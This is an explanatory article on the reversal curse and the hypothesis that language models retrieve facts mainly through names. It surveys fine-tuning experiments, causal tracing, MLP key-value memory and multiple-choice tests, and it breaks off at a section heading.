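# Name-anchored recall: why language models find facts by name and often fail when a question starts from a description

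## What is the difference between asking by name and asking by description?

Name-anchored recall is the hypothesis that large language models retrieve stored facts about a person, work, place or organisation mainly through its name. A model therefore tends to answer correctly when a question gives the name, but often fails when the question only describes the thing. The hypothesis grew out of research on the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when given B.

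A common example in this research is the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Researchers invented her, so a model can have learned the fact only from the training text they supplied. "Who is Daphne Barrington?" asks by name, while "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" asks for the name from a description. Anyone who remembers the sentence can answer both questions, but a language model that learned it in training may answer the first and fail completely on the second.

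An *entity* is the particular person, work, place or organisation that a fact is about. A *description* picks out an entity by a role, deed or attribute without giving its name, though it may contain the name of something else, such as a film title. The Barrington sentence is a *name-first fact* because the training text puts the name before the description, while "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne" is a *description-first fact*. These two labels refer only to the wording of the training text. For questions, a *name-to-description question* gives the name and asks for the description, and a *description-to-name question*, or description-first query, gives the description and asks for the name.

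### What a language model does with a question

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that its basic task is next-token prediction, which means computing how probable each possible next token is, given a stretch of text. To write an answer, the program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the token that came next in the training text more probable.

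Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of *layers*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. In each layer, *attention* first adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from other positions. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward layer, then processes each vector separately. In the models discussed here, attention can only draw on earlier positions, so the vector at "Barrington" can take in "Daphne" but not the film title that comes later in the sentence. Only the last position has access to the whole text, and the model's prediction comes from there.

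Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of documents, and researchers use it to insert invented facts into a model that already handles English. A fact can also appear in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. The model can then retrieve the fact from the prompt through attention, so the fact need not be stored in its weights.

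This kind of training has a direction built into it. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, set out the reason. A left-to-right model assigns a text of *L* tokens the probability

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

where every factor is the probability of one token given those before it. Training on the Barrington sentence raises the probability of the description given the name. A description-to-name question calls for the probability of the name given the description, which is a different quantity, and no factor in the formula for that sentence contains it. Whether it rises anyway, as a side effect of the training, is something only an experiment can settle.

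### The reversal curse experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities and paired them at random, with each description meant to fit only one person. This uniqueness matters because many sentences with "is" cannot be reversed ("the apple is red"). The dataset had three groups of 30 facts. In one group the name came first, in another the description came first, and in the third each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models might learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

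The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on this material and then tested the two one-order groups with wordings that the training text had not included. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters (individual weights), gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
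|---|---|---|
| Name-first | 50.0% (name given) | 0.0% (description given) |
| Description-first | 96.7% (description given) | 0.1% (name given) |

In the left-hand column, scores are higher for producing a name from a description than for producing a description from a name. This doesn't necessarily mean that descriptions are better cues. Berglund and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that a two-word name is easier to reproduce exactly than a long phrase about an underwater symphony. The main finding is in the right-hand column. Picking one of the 30 names at random would score about 3%, so a score of zero is worse than guessing.

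Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* and found the likely reason. They compared the probabilities the model gave to four candidate names after each description. Guessing would have scored 25%, but accuracy was again near zero. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model consistently gave higher probabilities to names that had followed a description somewhere in training, which the names of celebrities in the name-first group never had.

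Exact-match scoring could miss learning that made the correct name more probable but not the top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of the correct name after its description with that of a random name from the same dataset. They tested twelve fine-tuned models, three at each size, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In eleven, the random name was slightly more probable on average. This measure therefore detected no benefit from learning the name-first sentence when the models had to go from description to name.

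They also tried to remove the effect by varying the training settings, switching to a model from Meta's Llama family and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but the reverse score stayed at or near zero. When they put the fact in the prompt, three of the four GPT-3 sizes reversed it every time in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one direction and about 97% in the other. So the models could reverse a fact, and had difficulty only when they had to recall it from their weights.

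In another experiment in the same paper, order also mattered when the training text contained no people or descriptions. The text consisted of instructions linking a question to an answer, written either as "Answer *question* with *answer*" or as "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Llama models scored above 80% on held-out questions when the instruction put the question first, and below 7% when it put the answer first.

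To test recall about real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked.

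This second result is weaker evidence than the first, as the paper acknowledges. Its explanation, that few documents mention the parent before the celebrity, is a conjecture because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. The test also used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the easy direction. And GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower its score in the harder direction. However, the scoring was generous, since one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success (the average over single attempts was 28%). Llama models that had not been trained to refuse questions also did better in the easy direction.

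These models are from 2023 and earlier, but the fine-tuning result also holds for newer ones, at least at small sizes. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a reasoning-oriented model, on facts pairing people with descriptions. The model scored 81% and 100% in the two trained directions and 0% in reverse both times. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma-3 4B had near-zero reverse accuracy on the fictitious celebrities, even though many other facts in the training set appeared in both orders.

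The reversal curse caused total failure in the fine-tuning tests, but large models do far better when asked about real facts, presumably because pretraining text states well-known facts many times and in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts drawn from Wikipedia. They called a question direct if it asked for the entity that came later in the source passage, and reverse if it asked for the one that came first. Of the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The nine-point gap fell to two when it could reason before answering, so the reversal curse is a moderate handicap for models of this class.

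### What the name-anchored hypothesis adds

The evidence so far concerns the order in which a fact is written. In the celebrity experiment, recall failed almost equally in both directions. Facts written name-first could not be recalled from the description (0.0%), and facts written description-first could almost never be recalled from the name (0.1%). These results don't show that names have a special role. If description-to-name questions are harder in everyday use, order alone could explain it, provided most writing about people mentions the name first.

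The parents test does not isolate the effect of names either. GPT-4 failed to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" even though the question contains a name. A name helps only if the model has stored something under it, and training on text that leads with Tom Cruise may store nothing under his mother's name.

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed that names matter in addition to order. They suggested that a model answering a question about a biographical fact tends to start from the names in the question and recall what it has stored under them, a tendency they call a *thinking bias*. A *retrieval key* is the internal pattern that must be present for a model to read out a stored fact. In these terms, their claim is that models use names as the keys, possibly because their early layers gather a person's stored attributes at the name.

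Language models can recall a fact from a description, so the strictest form of the claim, that names are the only possible keys, is false. For facts it had learned with the description first, GPT-3 answered 96.7% of questions that gave the description and asked for the name. The remaining claim is that recall starts from the name when a question includes one, even though descriptions can also serve as keys for facts learned in that order.

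A multiple-choice question can distinguish name-anchored recall from the plain reversal curse because it contains both a description and names. Suppose a model has learned the description-first sentence about Uriah Hawthorne. Both accounts predict that it will answer correctly when asked, without options, who composed "Abyssal Melodies". They differ when the same question comes with four names to choose from. If only order matters, the description should still lead the model to "Uriah Hawthorne", and it only has to pick the matching option. If recall starts from names, the model begins with the four candidates, and none of them brings up the symphony because the model learned this fact with the name at the end. Its accuracy should then fall to 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

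A name-first fact should behave the opposite way. The model fails an open question about the director of "A Journey Through Time", but a list that includes Daphne Barrington gives it the missing name, and it can check what it has stored under each name. This improvement is compatible with an order-only account, because going from the listed name to its description is the trained direction. But that account doesn't readily explain why, for description-first facts, including the right answer in the question makes the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues reported this drop in the open-weight models they fine-tuned, and it is the main evidence that names play a special role.

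## Why would a name act as a key inside the network?

Lin and colleagues suggested that names act as keys because a model's early layers gather a person's stored attributes at the name. Several research groups have looked for this process directly by damaging or blocking parts of a model's calculation and measuring how the answer changes. Their results plausibly explain why names work well as keys, and indicate what a model would have to learn before a description could also serve as one.

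### The MLP as a key-value memory

Much of this work starts from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that its formula has the form of a lookup. If x is the vector at some position, the output of the MLP (leaving out constant terms) is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ.

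The *keys* kᵢ and the *values* vᵢ are vectors of weights that stay fixed once training ends. The dot product kᵢ · x multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when x points in roughly the same direction as the key and close to zero when they have little in common. In the simplest case, f turns negative results into zero, so each value enters the output in proportion to how well its key matches the input. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the typical number of key-value pairs in a layer as four times the length of x. At that ratio, a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries would have about 16,000 pairs per layer.

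To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key matched text about television shows, and another matched military text ending in "base" or "bases". Keys in the lower layers mostly picked up surface features such as a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics.

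A key can match any pattern that helped with prediction during training, so if names have a special role, it must come from what models learn rather than from the arithmetic.

The retrieval key for a fact is better understood as the whole vector x, which activates many pairs at once, because a fact does not normally have a single kᵢ to itself. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that scored highest in the layer's combined output was not the highest-scoring word for any individual pair.

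### A memory that holds one fact

A very small memory shows why such a lookup runs in one direction. Leave out the function f and store a single pair in the matrix W = v kᵀ, in which each entry is one number from v times one number from k. (Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix.) Let k be the vector that the network forms when it reads "Daphne Barrington", and let v stand for the content "director of 'A Journey Through Time'". With three invented numbers in each vector,

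k = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1).

W then has zeros in its first two rows and (0.6, 0.8, 0) in its third. For an input x, W x = (k · x) v, so the output is v scaled by how well x matches k. The last row of the table uses a vector d = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) for a description that the network represents in a way unrelated to k.

| Input | Match with the key | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The name, k | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 | (0, 0, 1), which is v |
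| The stored content, v | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| A description, d | 0.48 − 0.40 + 0 = 0.08 | (0, 0, 0.08) |

This memory returns the content, v, in full when the input is the name, a faint trace of v when the input is the description, and nothing when the input is the content itself. No input can make it produce the name, because every output is a multiple of v.

In a sense the matrix contains the link in both directions, since swapping its rows and columns gives Wᵀ, and Wᵀv gives back k. But a language model only multiplies by W when it processes text, so it cannot run the lookup backwards. To get from the description to the name, it needs a second memory, such as k dᵀ, which training has to store separately.

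Real memories store many pairs in the same matrix. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes one that adds up such products for a whole vocabulary. Each token's vector still retrieves its own stored output because the vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular. This is easy to achieve when vectors have many dimensions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a match of about 1/64, or 0.016. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that deep learning in general can be interpreted this way, since any multiplication by a weight matrix can count as retrieving stored information scaled by the input.

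The example assumes that d has almost nothing in common with k. If earlier layers turned the description into a vector close to k, the memory would respond to it just as it responds to the name. Whether a description works therefore depends partly on what happens before the lookup.

### Causal tracing finds the lookup at the name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the lookup in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

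1. In the clean run, the researchers record every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but reset one internal vector to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information on which the answer depends.

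Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. When the researchers restored the MLP and attention contributions separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. A second group of influential vectors appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there.

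Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts at the place they had found. They treated one MLP weight matrix as a memory like W above. For the key k* they took the vector at the subject's last token, averaged over a range of lead-in texts, and for the value v* they searched for a vector that made the model give a new answer. If k* has length 1, and if one ignores a correction that protects the other stored pairs, the edit is

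W_new = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ.

This adds a rank-one matrix that makes k* retrieve v* instead of its previous value. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made a false new answer more probable than the true one in all test cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. It had little effect on answers about similar subjects, for which the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits at the last subject token worked better than edits at other tokens.

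The paper also notes that these edits work in only one direction. Editing the model's memory of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The one-fact memory behaves the same way. However, the reversed sentence also opens with a phrase that contains a name, "Seattle", so the result is evidence that stored links run one way but doesn't show that names make better keys than descriptions.

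### From the name to the answer in three steps

Causal tracing shows where important information is located, but not how it reaches the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

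Information can only move between positions through attention, so the researchers blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier words. They did this over a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers.

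The 60% figure overstates the subject's role. These models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and in many prompts that token is part of the subject. When the researchers left the first position unblocked, the largest drop was 40%, but the order of events stayed the same.

They also tested which part of the name mattered by letting the prompt's last position attend to only one of the name's tokens. The model usually kept its prediction if that was the name's last token. Otherwise, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. From these and further tests, Geva and colleagues derived a sequence of three steps.

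In **subject enrichment**, MLPs in the early layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To see these attributes, the researchers converted the vector into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They also counted how many of the top 50 words occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was 4.1% for the average of the name's original token vectors in GPT-2, and it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30%.

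In a prompt like the one about Beats Music, enrichment happens without information about the question because "Music" comes before "is owned by" and can't attend to it. The model therefore loads many facts about the company and selects one later.

**Arrival of the relation.** Meanwhile, the last position takes in the words that specify the requested attribute (the relation). *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, at this position, the relation began to control the output in the middle layers and the entity only in the late ones. The order was the same across four model architectures and eight kinds of prompt, which covered grammar and symbols as well as facts.

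In the extraction step, attention in the upper layers brings the matching attribute from the subject to the last position. In 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 and 76.7% for GPT-J, at least one attention update to that position had the final answer as its top word. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so it is mostly selected during extraction. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers replaced the subject's vector with an earlier, less enriched version, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

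The sequence doesn't cover every case, since nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts showed no extraction by attention. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar sequence as the standard account but adds that later research has found several mechanisms whose effects add up.

Names suit this kind of processing, although none of these experiments tested why. A name usually consists of the same tokens in every document, so the network forms a similar vector at its last token each time. Training can associate many attributes with that vector. Descriptions of the same person vary in wording and often share words with descriptions of other people.

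### Do newer models recall facts in the same way?

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and models with a different design might keep their facts elsewhere. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Under causal tracing, most GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern, in which early MLPs have a large effect at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the early attention layers also had a large effect at that token. The researchers concluded that attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall in these models.

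Their own tests gave conflicting results on this. In one, they restored the subject's vector but held one component at its corrupted value, to see how much of the recovery passed through that component. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, holding back the most important MLP layer removed 83.6% of the recovery, while holding back the most important attention layer removed only 8.3%. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer. They give more weight to another test, in which they completely switched off five neighbouring attention or MLP layers. Early attention mattered a great deal in Qwen in that test, but a small Llama model also depended on it, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

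Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a smaller difference. They ran causal tracing on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in both models the main early site was the MLP at the last subject token. Qwen's early attention also contributed, but less than the MLP. Early attention thus seems to contribute more in Qwen than in GPT-2, but how much it contributes relative to the MLPs is still unclear.

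Choe and colleagues found the same pattern for subjects of only one token, so it can't be explained solely by attention combining the parts of a name, for instance by bringing "Daphne" to the position of "Barrington". For name-anchored recall, where the early work happens matters more than how the two components divide it, and in both studies it happens largely at the name.

Park and Jo also tested two masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The last subject token was again the main early site, although its effect was weaker and more spread out, so the site does not depend on left-to-right reading. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that when one of these models, LLaDA-8B, has to fill in the subject instead of the object, the same process runs with the roles swapped. The object of a fact can therefore serve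 as the cue in a model whose training includes filling in subjects.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied enrichment layer by layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each of 2,000 prompts per model, they froze the entity's vector after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly. On average, the model needed no further processing of the entity after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. To see which layers the answer depended on, they then gave some layers vectors from a different entity, for example Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel in a question about her mother tongue. The answer usually depended on several layers, often with gaps between them. In more than 80% of cases, they found another, deeper set of layers that was also enough for a correct answer.

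These findings count against the idea that a fact sits in one layer. They may also explain why researchers can often edit a fact at a layer other than the one where tracing locates it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes any step that recall needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. The entity's position was still essential. When they overwrote its vector after enrichment with another entity's vector, the model lost the correct answer in over 99% of cases.

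The name sets off retrieval, but the internal pattern that acts as the key need not look like the name. In the same study, Hochman and colleagues tried to read the entity's full name back out of its vector at each layer that recall had used. They succeeded in only 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Evidently a model doesn't have to form a readable record of who the person is before it retrieves a fact about them.

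### Facts stored in the name's own vector

In the key-value account, the name's vector works like an address, and the MLP weights store the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that the vector itself can contain the facts, as a sum of components, one for each relation, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. The MLP would then only have to pick out the component that matches the question.

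This arrangement is efficient. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors whose length grows in proportion to R log N can hold R facts about each of N subjects. If the vectors are instead random and fixed, then according to earlier theory the number of attention or MLP weights must grow roughly with N × R.

To test whether training produces this solution, they trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. They then froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts and rewrote only the subjects' vectors to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training. An MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have done this, so it must have learned a general method of selection. When the vectors were too short to hold everything, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers belonged to the right subject but a different relation.

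The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. The researchers trained simple linear decoders to predict an attribute from the vector at the last subject token. On known facts from a standard Wikipedia-based collection, the decoders ranked the right word first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, while always guessing the most common answer was right 14% to 18% of the time. The decoders worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, which fits gradual enrichment. These results show only that the information is present in a simple form, and the tests that establish how a model uses it were run on the small artificial models.

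If the geometric account is right, recall depends even more directly on the name, because a question that leaves out the name also leaves out the vector that holds the facts. The training task in these experiments also rewards the model for putting each answer into the subject's vector, but does not require the subject to appear in the answer's vector.

### Does the key include the wording of the question?

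All of this assumes that a fact has a fairly stable place in the network that a name can lead to. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) dispute that in *Knowledge Localization*. They studied "knowledge neurons", the individual MLP units that most affect the answer to a question. If such neurons belong to a fact, different wordings of the same question should lead to the same neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts failed this test under all three methods used. For those facts, only about 3% of the neurons appeared for more than one wording. Even for the facts that passed, the figure was at most 19%.

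The researchers chose the cut-off between passing and failing, and low overlap could partly reflect noise in how they find the neurons. They therefore also erased the neurons found for one wording and tested the model on the others. For facts that had failed the test, the erasure scored 0.34 on the original wording and 0.04 on the paraphrases. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the paraphrase score to 0.40 but also seriously damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. In another experiment, weakening the strongest attention connections made a question's own knowledge neurons less active and left others mostly unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects among them. They call this *query localization*.

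This is a good objection to the idea that a name alone is enough to retrieve a fact. The example facts in the paper, such as Christoph Ahlhaus's position as mayor, have named subjects, so the neurons changed even though the name did not. The three-step account is compatible with this. Words that come after a name cannot alter the vector at the name, because attention only reaches backwards. Neurons that vary with those words must therefore do so at later positions, where the model works out the relation and extracts the answer. This would also help to explain why 96.4% of paraphrases reflected the edits by Meng and colleagues, since the edits changed what the model retrieves at the name.

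Under query localization, the key is therefore the name combined with the way the question asks about it. This doesn't make descriptions any easier to use. If a new wording can shift recall to different neurons even when the name stays the same, a question that also drops the name is even further from the model's training examples.

### What a description would need

The prompts in these studies mostly had named subjects, such as the Space Needle, Beats Music and Angela Merkel, and in several of the studies the researchers kept only prompts that the model already answered correctly. The results therefore explain how recall works when a name is present and the model succeeds. They don't include a comparison between naming a person and describing them, and the consequences for descriptions are an inference from the mechanism. (Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test by using saliency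 scores to estimate how much the names in a question influence the answer.)

The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" contains the film's name, so enrichment can take place at the name's last token, "Time". To answer, the model has to either load "Daphne Barrington" there as an attribute of the film or produce her name later from the combination of film and relation. Both require a stored link that starts from the title, but the name-first sentence about Barrington only provides a link that starts from her name.

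Recall is even harder from a description that contains no name. In "the composer of the first underwater symphony", the last token is "symphony", which appears in many other texts and on its own would bring up facts about symphonies in general. Attention first has to bring "composer", "first" and "underwater" to that position or a later one, and together they must produce a vector distinctive enough to act as a key. Some MLP must then hold a value for that key that leads to "Uriah Hawthorne". Other wordings of the description must also produce nearly the same vector, or each will need its own link to the name.

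Models can learn all this, as GPT-3 did when its training text put the descriptions first. A description can therefore act as a key, but the mechanism gives no reason to expect a model to learn that key from a sentence that starts with the name.

Timing may also cause a problem when a question asks for a fact about someone it only describes, such as the birthplace of the film's director. In the models that Hochman and colleagues studied, enrichment was usually complete within the first quarter of the layers. If a model doesn't identify the director as Daphne Barrington until the middle layers, the early MLPs that would have added her birthplace have already run at that position. The deeper backup routes might still supply it, since they finished on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. But the researchers found those routes by interfering with the models, and they don't know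 whether a model uses them when it answers normally.

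## What happens when facts are taught name-first and description-first?

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on facts about invented people, half written name-first and half description-first. They then gave the models each person's name and asked for the description, and gave the description and asked for the name, both with and without a list of possible answers. The models could use name-first facts in three of these four kinds of question, but description-first facts in only one.

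### How the experiment worked

The people came from the two one-order groups in Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset. One description-first template read "Hailed as *description*, *name* stands as a symbol of hope." The training set contained 1,800 short documents, with 30 paraphrases for each of 60 people. The models went through it three times (three *epochs*), so each fact appeared about 90 times, always in the same order.

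The six models were the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, two Vicuna models of the same sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. All could already follow instructions, which a multiple-choice test requires. The researchers trained each model to predict every token in a document, including a name at the start of a sentence. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

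The test had 4 open-ended questions and 30 multiple-choice questions for each person in each direction, for totals of 480 and 3,600. The four options in each multiple-choice question came from the same group of 30 people, so a model could not identify the right name from its being the only one that came first, or last, in the training text.

Lin and colleagues scored open-ended answers by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the expected answer that also appear in the response. A wrong description can score above zero if it shares words with the right one, so a score of 5% or 6% doesn't necessarily mean the model got a few answers right. For multiple choice, they checked whether the response contained the correct option.

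### The results

The table shows percentage scores for two of the six models and for a much larger model that Lin and colleagues tested later. "Name → description" means the question contains the name and the model must supply the description.

| Training order | Model | Open-ended, name → description | Open-ended, description → name | Multiple choice, name → description | Multiple choice, description → name |
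|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-first | Llama 2 7B | 92.3 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 3.3 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| Description-first | Llama 2 7B | 6.5 | 93.6 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 5.5 | 95.8 | 24.1 | 26.7 |

The open-ended columns show the familiar reversal curse.

For name-first facts, the reversal curse largely disappears when the question lists four names. Llama 2 7B scored 0.3% without the list and 64.8% with it, about the same as its multiple-choice score in the trained direction. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B who directed "A Journey Through Time", it wrongly answered Cora Bellingham. When they gave it four names that included both Bellingham and Daphne Barrington, it correctly chose Barrington. The link between Barrington and the film was already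 in the model's weights, but the model could only use it when her name was in the prompt.

The near-zero score that Lampinen and colleagues found for Gemini 1.5 Flash also came from a choice among four names, but they did not show the model those names. They used a different model and a somewhat different training set, so this is not a controlled comparison. It suggests that the names help because the model can read them, and not just because they narrow the choice to four people.

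Description-first facts gave the opposite result. All six models could name the person when asked without answer options, scoring between 84.6% and 94.2%. But their multiple-choice scores were between 22.3% and 31.4%, about what guessing would produce, compared with 64.8% to 78.3% on name-first facts.

Both multiple-choice scores for description-first facts are difficult to explain by training order alone. When a question gives a name and lists four descriptions, the model could recall a name from each description, which is the trained direction, and see which one matches. It apparently does the reverse with name-first facts, recalling a description from each listed name. If only the order of the training text mattered, the two tasks should be about equally difficult, but Llama 2 7B scored 64.8% when the options were names it had learned first and 28.2% when they were descriptions it had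 learned first.

### Correct without options, at chance with them

The other score is more surprising because the model can produce the answer. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B who composed "Abyssal Melodies", it repeated the description and added that this was "none other than Uriah Hawthorne". When they asked the same question with four names to choose from, it chose Leona Hargrove, although Hawthorne was the first option.

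A person who knew the answer would recall the name and look for it in the list. Suppose Llama 2 7B did this, and guessed whenever its recall failed. Treating its open-ended score of 93.6% as the share of correct answers, it would get

0.936 + 0.064 × 0.25 = 0.952,

or about 95% of the questions right. It actually got 26.8%. One can also work backwards from a multiple-choice score *s* to the share *k* of questions that the model answered from knowledge, again assuming that it guessed the rest:

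k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

This gives about 2% for description-first facts and 53% for name-first facts. On the description-first facts, the model's choices were unrelated to the right answer. The wrong options did not systematically mislead it, since that would have pushed its score well below 25%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the thinking bias. When the model is asked to write out its recall steps, those steps support this explanation.

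The answer format may also contribute. In its open-ended reply, the model wrote the description immediately before the name, which recreated the sequence it had seen in training. The multiple-choice instructions asked for a reply of the form "I choose option", which left no room to write the description first. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the models answered most questions about name-first facts under the same instructions. But a description may work as a cue only when the text around it closely resembles the training text, while a name may work in more varied contexts. Names and descriptions would still differ, but less than if the models always had to start from names.

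### Checks against simpler explanations

The name-first facts provide much of the control, because each model learned both groups of facts in the same training run and answered the same kinds of question about them. If fine-tuning had made the models worse at multiple choice in general, scores on name-first facts would have dropped to chance too.

Lin and colleagues ran several further checks:

- **General ability.** They tested the models before and after training on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Scores changed by between −2.0 and +0.5 percentage points, so the models had not forgotten how to answer such questions.
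- **Unfamiliar format.** They put three worked examples in the prompt and added the base versions of Llama 2, which had no chat training. Description-first facts still scored between 23.0% and 28.5%, and name-first facts between 46.0% and 77.1%.
- **Overfitting.** A model that memorises its training sentences too rigidly may lose the ability to answer differently worded questions. The open-ended scores of Llama 2 7B and 13B showed no such decline during training.
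- **Model size.** They repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 70B named the person for 97.5% of description-first facts but scored only 25.5% and 27.0% on the two multiple-choice tasks.

The 70B runs reused the small models' training settings because the researchers lacked the resources to search for better ones. This may be why Llama 2 70B scored only 80.4% on open-ended tests of name-first facts in the trained direction, lower than the smaller Llama models. For the six main models, the researchers chose the settings that performed best across all the tasks, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the chance-level scores.

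Random variation can't explain the gap either, even though each group has only 30 people. If each person counts as one observation, the standard error of a chance-level score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. The highest description-first score, 31.4%, is within one standard error of chance. The lowest name-first score among the six models, 64.8%, is five standard errors above chance.

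### Is it normal for options to make a model worse?

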